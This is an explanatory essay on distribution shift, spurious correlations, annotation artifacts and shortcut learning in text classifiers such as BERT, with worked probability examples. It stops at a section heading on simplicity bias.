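# Distribution shift, spurious correlations and the limits of learned text classifiers

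## What a text classifier learns from, and what can change afterwards

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort reviews into positive and negative, and online platforms use them to flag abusive comments. To build one, developers usually have people label thousands of texts, then use a training procedure to adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier tends to do well on texts like the ones it learned from, but it often does worse on texts from another source, period or group of writers.

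People often say these failures happen because such models only track statistical regularities. This is partly right, but it combines claims of very different strength, and some of the errors people use it to explain have other causes. For example, a human reader who sees "Great, another update" without knowing who wrote it or why will also sometimes misread it. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary, mostly from probability theory.

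### Training, and the test that follows it

A labelled dataset is a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x$ is a text and each $y$ is its label. Statisticians treat the pairs as draws from a joint probability distribution $P(X, Y)$, called the training distribution, which factors as $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. $P(X)$ describes the mix of texts, such as how many are film reviews, are long, or were written by teenagers. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each label for a particular text. Nobody knows $P$ itself, and the developer has only the sample.

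Training also needs a measure of error. A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a number, and the usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave the correct label 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is simply ordinary training, looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the model $f_\theta$) with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

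$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The developer wants a low loss on future texts, the true risk $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the average training loss can be relied on to estimate this risk only when future texts come from the same distribution as the training examples and there are enough examples. If the distribution changes, a low training loss no longer guarantees a low true risk. ERM also gives every example the same weight, so a model can misclassify every text of a kind that makes up one percent of the dataset with little increase in its average loss.

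Many of the classifiers in this literature are fine-tuned, meaning that the developer takes a language model such as BERT, already pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, and continues training it by ERM on the labelled examples. A large language model can also classify text without further training. The user puts the text and the possible labels into a prompt and takes the model's answer as the label. In that case, no single dataset defines the task. The relevant training distribution is everything the model was trained on, in pretraining and afterwards, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

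Developers test a text classifier by shuffling the labelled examples, training on most of them and measuring accuracy on the rest. This held-out test detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, because memorisation does not help with new ones. It detects few other problems, because the random split gives the test texts the same regularities as the training texts, including accidental ones.

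In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve that dataset in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three pass a held-out test, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses. This network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the shapes were put in new places. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

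A text classifier's held-out score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. Their sentiment classifier, trained on the film reviews in SST-2, scored 93.8 percent on that dataset and 94.4 percent on Yelp reviews of businesses. They also trained a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 90.1 percent on its own dataset, SNLI, but 77.9 percent on MultiNLI, which covers other genres, and 67.5 percent on a third dataset, RTE. The scores on the original datasets would not have predicted this difference between the two classifiers. However, a classifier trained on RTE reached only 75.1 percent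 on it, so part of the fall to 67.5 probably reflects a harder test.

### Three ways the distribution can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the data it is used on. The standard kinds differ in which part of $P(X, Y)$ changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Arora and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and applied to GoodReads book reviews. "Book" replaces "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. The classifier sees a lot of unfamiliar text, but the correct label for any given review stays the same.

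In label shift the proportions of the labels $P(Y)$ change, while $P(X \mid Y)$, the look of the texts under each label, stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter that learned from a dataset with 50 percent spam and then goes to work where only 10 percent of messages are spam. Spam looks the way it always did. But the filter now overestimates how likely it is, and Bayes' rule gives the correction:

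$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

A message with a 90 percent chance of being spam in the training mix had odds of 9:1. The overall odds of spam, before considering a message's wording, have since fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. This divides the message's odds by nine and makes them even. The filter's estimate was correct for the old mix, but the same wording now indicates only a 50 percent chance of spam.

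Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which means that the same text should now get a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Suppose a classifier for concert reviews learned from texts in which "sick" was a complaint, and reviewers now use it as praise. The label for "The drummer was sick" should change from negative to positive. Label definitions can also change, which the textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats as central to concept shift. For example, a platform might decide to start counting unsolicited newsletters as spam.

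These kinds of shift can overlap. For the message that went from 90 to 50 percent, $P(Y \mid X)$ changed too, so label shift usually comes with something that looks like concept shift. The exception is a task where the text determines the label with certainty. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that label shift and covariate shift can then occur together. It makes sense to reserve "concept shift" for changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ that new label proportions cannot explain. Terms like "temporal shift" can cover several kinds of shift at once. Lecture notes on distribution shift from the University of Pennsylvania treat changes over time, environment or subgroup as mostly separate from the kind of shift. A one-year delay, for example, can bring new topics, a new share of spam and new slang.

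Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to reconcile them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), without lasting success. Tamang and colleagues count the arrival of entirely new classes as concept shift. Arora and colleagues call this "semantic shift", as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, and use "background shift" for the move from films to books. New classes are a different problem from changed meanings, because a classifier with a fixed set of labels has no correct label to choose.

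### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the text that determines the label by the definition of the task. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not follow from that definition, so it can vanish or reverse in other data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, give the example "Jonny's movies are great." If Jonny's name is associated with positive labels in the training data, a model may rely on the name and then call "Cathy's movies are great" negative. Strictly, the label depends on whether the writer approves of the films. Yang and colleagues treat "great" as the decisive feature, but the word is only a sign of approval, which is reliable in most reviews but not in sarcastic ones.

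A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually uses. A dataset may contain dozens of accidental cues of which a given model relies on two, or none, so finding a cue in the data does not show that the model uses it. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their effects, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. They cite a case where BERT had to pick the correct line of argument, and the presence of "not" was enough to beat chance. The phenomenon is also named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in early twentieth-century Germany but relied on involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, as Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Clever Hans Mirage*. Hiding the questioner's face was in effect a test under distribution shift, and Hans could not answer without seeing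 the face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups by label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured this for BERT on MultiNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In MultiNLI, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the label "contradiction". This is an annotation artifact, a spurious correlation that comes from the way people wrote or labelled the data. Three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. BERT's test accuracy was 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent on its worst group. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training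 examples, or 0.7 percent. If the test set had the same proportions, a model could get every example in that group wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Besides measuring fairness to small groups, the worst-group figure shows how far overall accuracy can fall when the mix of groups changes. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so if the proportions of the six groups change and the texts within each group stay similar, it can fall as low as 65.7 percent but no lower.

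Researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, meaning that two things vary together by chance or because a third affects both. The correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, because the phase of the moon affects both, but brightness would still predict the tides fairly well. Few machine-learning researchers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found it in 12 (4 percent). In 126 papers (44 percent), the word referred to correlations that fail to generalise to unseen data, in 104 (36 percent) to correlations irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28 percent) to harmful ones and in 53 (18 percent) to ones a human would not use. Some papers used more than one of these definitions.

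These criteria can conflict. A spam filter that relies on the sender's country might generalise well and still treat people unfairly. A claim that a correlation generalises also needs to specify the distributions it covers, since no correlation holds across every conceivable distribution. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. The task-based definition above is closest to the relevance criterion, but its weakness is that someone has to decide what the task is.

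The surveys divide the field differently. Yang and colleagues separate "systematic data variance", such as the different vocabularies of different domains, from "distorted features", which a model wrongly learns from spurious patterns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, cover three lines of research: adversarial robustness (small edits designed to fool a model), domain generalisation (texts from other genres or populations) and dataset biases. They treat all three as covariate shift, but warn that a test meant to change only $P(X)$ can change more than that. An edit found by an algorithm may change the label that human readers would consider correct, and rebalancing a dataset to remove a bias may change the label proportions.

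Ye and colleagues survey spurious correlations across machine learning, including work on images. An earlier version, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), sorted most remedies by whether they change the data, the representations inside the model, or the learning strategy. Researchers still use different terms in this area, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is another attempt to unify the work done under the terms in its title.

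### Three meanings of "it only learns frequencies"

In frequency-based learning, the output depends on how often words, combinations or facts occurred in the training data. The complaint that a classifier learns only in this way can mean at least three things.

The narrowest approach is word counting. The model tallies how often each word appears with each label and combines the tallies. It ignores order and punctuation, so it gives the same answer to any two texts made of the same words. Yang and colleagues give an example of what this misses. In "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John", the speaker thanks four people. Without the first comma, Anna is the mother and the speaker thanks only three.

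Pattern matching is a much wider notion, in which the model may use any pattern of co-occurrence between texts and labels, however complex, such as "not" shortly before "good", or a paragraph of praise that ends in a request for a refund. Bell and Wang use "correlation" in this broad sense, for any observed relationship between two variables, linear or not. It is hard to say what this sense excludes, because even a rule for determining who is speaking, about whom, and whether they mean it would be, from the outside, a relationship between texts and labels. To be a substantive criticism, the complaint about pattern matching must therefore say something more, for instance that the patterns are superficial.

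Training favours whatever function scores well on the training distribution, and the model ends up with some approximation of it. Saying that a classifier fits its training distribution more or less restates empirical risk minimisation (ERM), so it is true of every trained model. It would be true even of a classifier that detected sarcasm perfectly, so it cannot explain why one classifier fails where another succeeds. The dispute is over whether a given classifier only counts words and, if it does more, whether the patterns it matches still hold when the distribution changes.

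### Six candidate causes of failure

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule of caution, modelled on the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's canon of 1903 for interpreting animal behaviour: do not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. As a check on success this is sensible. It is less help with failure, because a classifier can fail for reasons that involve no shortcut at all. The main candidates are these:

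- The input is rare. The training data held few texts like it, so the model had little to learn from.
- The model relies on a shortcut, and for this text the shortcut points to the wrong label.
- Context is missing. Something that determines the label, such as the identity of the writer or the previous message, is absent from the text the model receives.
- People dispute the label. Readers disagree with each other, or the author label (the writer's own) differs from the observer label (a reader's).
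- The label proportions have changed, as for the spam filter.
- Meanings have changed, either in the words or in the definition of the label.

Missing context and disputed labels do damage even when the distribution stays exactly the same. The best possible classifier for $P(X, Y)$ always picks the likeliest label, and its accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\max_{y} P(y \mid X)\right]$$

If people who post "Great, another update" mean it sarcastically six times in ten, a classifier that sees only those words can be right about them at most 60 percent of the time in the long run, however large the model. Researchers often set aside the possibility that the same text can have different correct labels. Li and colleagues note that for most language tasks researchers assume a fixed $P(Y \mid X)$, because people usually give a sentence the same label. Yang and colleagues classify annotation mistakes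 as noise in the data, which presumes that a correct label exists.

Errors caused by rare inputs are especially easy to confuse with errors caused by shortcuts. In MultiNLI's smallest group, entailment with negation, the negation words point to the wrong label and the model has also seen the fewest examples, so either could explain poor accuracy there. Training accuracy doesn't show which cause is responsible. The BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues fitted the unusual cases, getting 99.9 percent of the training examples right even in its worst group, but still did badly on new ones.

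## How word counts become predictions, and how datasets acquire misleading counts

The simplest text classifiers count words, and naive Bayes is the standard method for turning the counts into predictions. Suppose an airline has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and counts how many reviews of each kind contain a given word:

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
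| great | 300 | 60 | 5 |
| delayed | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| always | 40 | 40 | 1 |

To classify a new review, naive Bayes starts with the odds of the two labels before it has seen any words. Here they are 1:1, because the classes are equally large. It then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each word in the review:

$$\frac{P(+ \mid w_1, \dots, w_k)}{P(- \mid w_1, \dots, w_k)} = \frac{P(+)}{P(-)} \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(w_j \mid +)}{P(w_j \mid -)}$$

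Some versions also multiply in a factor for every absent word, but this one uses only the words present. The method is called "naive" because multiplying the ratios assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class.

"Great, delayed" has odds of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of being positive, which is a probability of 1/3, so the classifier correctly labels the review negative. Another passenger wrote "Great, as always" after the airline lost her luggage. If "as", like "always", is equally common in both classes, the odds are 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 and the probability of a positive review is 5/6, so the classifier wrongly labels her review positive.

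The counts are accurate. Of the 360 reviews that contain "great", 300 (5/6) are positive, so a classifier that relies on this word should be wrong about one time in six. In the first review, "delayed" outweighed "great". The second review has no word that could outweigh "great", and nothing in it refers to luggage. Counting more reviews would make the estimate of 5/6 more precise but would not correct the error.

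### What other models add to counting

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. "Great" contributes +1.61 to the log odds and "delayed" contributes −2.30, which gives −0.69, the logarithm of 0.5. Logistic regression also adds up one weight per word, but it fits all the weights together to minimise the average loss. This matters when words tend to occur together. If "lost" and "luggage" each had a ratio of 0.1 and always appeared together, naive Bayes would multiply the ratios and get odds of 1:100, even though the second word adds no information. Logistic regression can divide the weight between them and get the correct odds of 1:10.

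A classifier that only adds up evidence from separate words can't learn some simple datasets. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a four-text toy sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once under each label, so all the naive Bayes ratios are 1 and the classifier can only guess. Logistic regression can't classify all four texts correctly either. Adding the scores of the two positive texts gives the sum of the four word weights plus twice the constant term, and adding the scores of the two negative texts gives the same total. That total would have to be above zero for the positive texts to be classified correctly and below zero for the negative ones.

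A neural network can solve it, because its inner layers respond to combinations of words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that the first layer of a transformer, the type of network used in BERT, is still much like a list of word features with their positions attached. The later layers combine these features, so "good" can count for one label after "very" and for the other after "not". Pretraining also gives the network similar internal representations for words that appear in similar contexts, so it can often treat "postponed" like "delayed" even if "postponed" appears in none of the labelled reviews.

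None of this recovers the fact that the luggage was lost. As with "Great, another update", a network could at best learn how often people mean the phrase sarcastically. That would give a better estimate than the word "great" alone.

### Predicting from one sentence of two

In 2018, two research groups showed how well a classifier could predict labels from words that should have been of little use. They used natural language inference, where the label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should be about as accurate as one that always guesses the most common label.

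Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, the largest datasets for the task. For SNLI, each worker read the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences, one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed the premises and trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 percent for genres in the training data and 52.3 percent for new ones, compared with about 35 percent for guessing.

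Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat guessing on six but did no better than guessing on the other four, including SICK and MPE. Its 69.0 percent accuracy on SNLI was only two points above fastText's, so most of the usable signal was probably in words and word pairs. The hypotheses in those four datasets came from rules or edits to existing sentences. The network also beat guessing on some datasets built this way, so the method of construction doesn't explain everything, but the largest gains were on datasets for which people had written new sentences.

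Judging by these words, workers often contradicted a caption about some activity by writing that the person was sleeping or that nobody was there. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. True sentences tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument", while sentences that were only possibly true added a detail or a purpose, which made them longer. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions, which showed workers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the strongest signs of entailment.

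These are annotation artifacts, but a high score from the hypothesis alone does not always come from one. On SPR, a dataset that researchers generated from templates, the network of Poliak and colleagues scored 86.6 percent without the premise, more than the best published result with it. Many of the hypotheses were statements like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without reading a premise. In another dataset, FN+, bad grammar was a sign of a false hypothesis, because its makers produced false hypotheses by replacing a word with an unsuitable one, as in "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

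The tests show that a classifier could get this far with half the input, but not whether classifiers that see both sentences ignore the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop fits that conclusion, but a model that used only fastText's cues would have got every hard example wrong, so this one must have used something else too. According to Proebsting and Poliak's *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Srikanth and Rudinger later found that models do use the premise in practice.

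Replacing the crowd workers with language models has made the artifacts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. It scored between 86 and 96 percent, compared with 72 percent on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly in contradictions. Naive Bayes passed 60 percent on each of the three machine-written datasets using just ten words. On the original SNLI, naive Bayes with its full vocabulary scored 64 percent, only eight points below BERT. Researchers still train one-sentence classifiers to find and counteract artifacts, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

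### Competency problems

A word like "sleeping" clearly has no business predicting entailment. It is less clear what to say about "great" in a review, which is a real sign of approval and still misleads. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest possible position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

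$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

and they argue that language understanding should be treated as a task of this kind. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and judges the whole text. On this view every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

Real datasets do not look like this, and Gardner and colleagues model the difference as biased sampling. Someone draws examples from an ideal distribution in which the assumption holds. Whenever a certain word turns up with the negative label, the person rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Take 200 ideal reviews that contain "great", 100 positive and 100 negative. With $r = 0.8$, all 100 positive reviews survive but only 20 of the negative ones do, so 5/6 of the remaining reviews are positive, the same proportion as at the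 airline. In general,

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

which rises from 0.5 without any bias to 1 when the person rejects every negative example. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anyone actually writes or collects texts like this. The model is meant to imitate the outcome of many different biases, such as an example in the instructions that puts certain words in workers' minds.

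To find the affected words, they use a $z$-statistic, which measures how far the observed proportion $\hat{p}$ is from the expected proportion $p_0$, in units of the variation that chance would produce over $n$ occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

For "great", $\hat{p}$ is 0.833, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 360, so $z$ is about 12.6. In the most extreme real cases, $z$ is much higher. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 SNLI training examples with the word "nobody" labeled "contradiction" and 13 with another label. SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is 1/3 and $z$ is about 68.

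The number of occurrences matters as much as the proportion. With two labels, solving the formula for $\hat{p}$ gives the proportion at which a word reaches a given $z$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary, so they set a strict significance threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label 75 percent of the time to reach that threshold, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5 percent. Suppose a word has a slight bias of $r = 0.1$, which makes the true proportion 52.6 percent. The expected $z$ is about 0.5 at 100 occurrences, far below the threshold, and 5.3 at 10,000, just above it. The bias is the same size in both cases, and collecting more data in the same way makes it easier to detect but does not reduce it.

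A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to matter, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether models had learned the less extreme ones. They gave single words as input to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The high-$z$ words included ordinary ones like "there", "for" and "to". For a model fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

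### Eisenstein's objection

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this approach groups very different correlations together. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive labels. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. The words also differ in how replacing them affects the label. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" keeps the label the same, while changing it to "The pizza was greasy" reverses it.

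He makes the point precise with a small grammar that generates sentences from a food, a verb phrase and an adjective. Suppose that 75 percent of the positive sentences are about pizza, against 25 percent of the negative ones, where most are about sushi. Writers express a positive opinion directly 90 percent of the time ("was delicious") and by negation 10 percent of the time ("wasn't disappointing"). For negative opinions the figures are 80 and 20 percent. Then three kinds of word are correlated with the label:

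- "Pizza" is three times as common in positive sentences, because these reviewers happen to prefer it.
- "Wasn't" is twice as common in negative sentences, because people negate more when they complain.
- "Delicious" and other words of praise are 4.5 times as common in positive sentences, because most people say what they mean directly.

Removing the preference for pizza would remove the first correlation. To remove the other two, writers would also have to use negation in exactly half of their sentences, whatever their opinion. No real population writes like that, and it would be odd to call that a bias. Eisenstein adds that even in a perfectly balanced dataset, swapping "delicious" for "disappointing" would reverse the label. So whether a word predicts the label on its own doesn't show whether changing it would change the label. He concludes that someone has to know the task to decide which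 correlations are spurious.

This disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who wants accurate sentiment labels should use "amazing", and they want to exclude it only when the aim is to test understanding of language. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for predicting where a classifier will fail. A change of reviewers could easily reverse the correlation with "pizza", whereas "delicious" would lose its predictive value only if the word changed its meaning or people used negation or sarcasm much more often. The $z$-statistic is still useful as a first screening for words to examine more closely.

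### The limits of balancing

Adding, removing or reweighting examples can even out the counts, but Schwartz and Stanovsky use their four toy texts to show that balancing single words is not enough. Each word in those texts is balanced, yet a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and "not good" negative. It will then get "not very good" wrong, because the text contains "very good". Balancing word pairs too would require adding a copy of each text with the opposite label, such as a negative "very good", which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal from a dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove the harmful correlations and keep the useful ones.

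Serrano and colleagues tried balancing on real data by weighting the training examples so that the labels were as even as possible for every word with at least 100 occurrences. They then fine-tuned new models on the weighted data. They measured bias as the gap between a model's accuracy on test examples in which a word had its usual label and its accuracy on those in which it had an unusual one. The gap shrank somewhat, but strong evidence of bias remained, even in models without pretraining. The weighting also strengthened the correlations between word pairs and labels in the training data.

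"Nobody" is hard to balance across the three labels. The 13 examples that are not contradictions would have to carry two-thirds of the weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Every accidental phrase in those 13 sentences would gain the same weight. Removing examples has a similar side effect. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting all the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

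Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing would be undesirable even if it worked, because readers often have to rely on what is usually true when context goes unsaid. If the airline deleted 240 of its 300 positive reviews with "great", naive Bayes would give "Great, as always" a probability of 1/2. This discards the information that five in six such reviewers are satisfied, though it looks more cautious in the case of the lost luggage. Models can also be too confident. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews gave a 99.99 percent probability of positive to "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be positive or negative. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models that can decline to answer in such cases. They accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think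 models should not rely on.

### Three causal routes to a spurious correlation

A high $z$ shows that a word and a label are correlated, but not why, and the reason determines when the correlation will stop holding. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to analyse the possible reasons, and three are especially relevant to text.

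A MultiNLI worker who has to write a contradiction starts with the label and chooses words to fit it, and the quickest way is to add "not" or "never". Since the label causes the word, the correlation is spurious only in the task-based sense, because a negation word in the hypothesis does not determine how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The correlation will weaken when the sentences come from people who were not writing to fit a given label.

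A word and a label can be correlated because a third factor affects both. Consider a classifier that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more generous with their votes. The type of product then makes phrases like "I loved every page" correlate with helpful votes, even though cheerfulness does not make a review more useful. This correlation changes when the classifier is used at a shop that sells few books.

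The way examples are selected for a dataset can create a correlation between unrelated properties. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, with 20 excellent films in each group, and a dataset of reviews includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only the 20 excellent horror films get enough reviews, while 90 of the comedies do, including all the excellent ones, then every horror film in the dataset is excellent, compared with 22 percent of the comedies. A phrase like "the ghost in the cellar" then predicts a high rating. Genre and quality are unrelated among all 200 films, so the phrase stops being a reliable predictor when the classifier is also used on reviews of the less popular films.

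Whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label is sometimes open to interpretation. Eisenstein observes that a writer may have an opinion first and then express it, in which case the label causes the text, while an annotator has to read the text before choosing a label. Author labels therefore tend to cause the text, while observer labels tend to result from it. Helpfulness votes are clearly observer labels, since readers vote after reading.

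Veitch and colleagues used helpfulness votes to measure what happens when a correlation reverses. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and set separate thresholds for "helpful" so that 30 percent of positive reviews and 70 percent of negative ones counted as helpful. A classifier that used only sentiment could score 70 percent on this data. In one test set they reversed the pattern, so that 80 percent of positive reviews counted as helpful and the same classifier would score 20 percent. BERT with ordinary training did worse than chance on that test set, so it must have relied heavily on sentiment.

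They then added a penalty during training to discourage this, and the right penalty depended on the causal route. For the helpfulness votes, where they had imitated a common cause, penalising any overall difference between the predictions for positive and negative reviews worked. They also trained BERT to recognise whether a review was about clothing, a task in which the label comes before the text, and selected examples so that the label correlated with sentiment. For this task, penalising the difference only among reviews with the same label worked. The penalty that had helped with the votes made this classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

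## Why training favours the easier feature

A classifier can come to rely on a shortcut for two reasons. In some datasets the shortcut is the best predictor of the training labels, so even a perfect learner would use it. In others the core feature alone would be enough to predict the labels, but ordinary training still produces a model that relies on the shortcut.

### When the shortcut is the best predictor

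Suppose the airline invites satisfied passengers to post reviews through its app, which adds a line saying so. The line is present in 95 percent of positive reviews and absent from 95 percent of negative ones. The core feature is the wording, which matches the label 90 percent of the time because some passengers are sarcastic. Half of the reviews are positive, and among reviews with the same label, the line and the wording are independent. The assumption behind naive Bayes therefore holds, and the two features contribute

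$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20$$

to the log odds. When they agree, the contributions add up to 5.14, a probability of 99.4 percent. When they conflict, the line wins by 0.75, a probability of 68 percent. The best possible classifier sides with the line in every conflict and is right 95 percent of the time. It would have the same accuracy if it ignored the wording, which only affects its confidence.

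The airline then starts using the app to handle complaints, and the line now matches the label only 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 reviews:

| Which feature matches the label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 855 | 45 |
| Only the line | 95 | 5 |
| Only the wording | 45 | 855 |
| Neither | 5 | 95 |

The classifier's accuracy falls from 95 to 5 percent, although a classifier that used only the wording would still be 90 percent accurate. Its confidence doesn't reveal the failure. It assigns 99.4 percent confidence to its predictions on the 140 reviews where the line and the wording agree, but only 45 of those predictions are correct.

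More data from the same source would not help, because the classifier already makes the best use of the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate predictor for those photographs would have to use the ink.

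### When the core feature would be enough

Now suppose that no passenger is ever sarcastic, so the wording always matches the label. The line then adds no information beyond the wording, and the best classifier for the training distribution ignores it. That classifier would also stay accurate however people's use of the app changed. The classifier that ordinary training (ERM) is meant to find is therefore the right one, but in practice training often fails to find it. Researchers have proposed several partly overlapping explanations.

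### Simplicity bias

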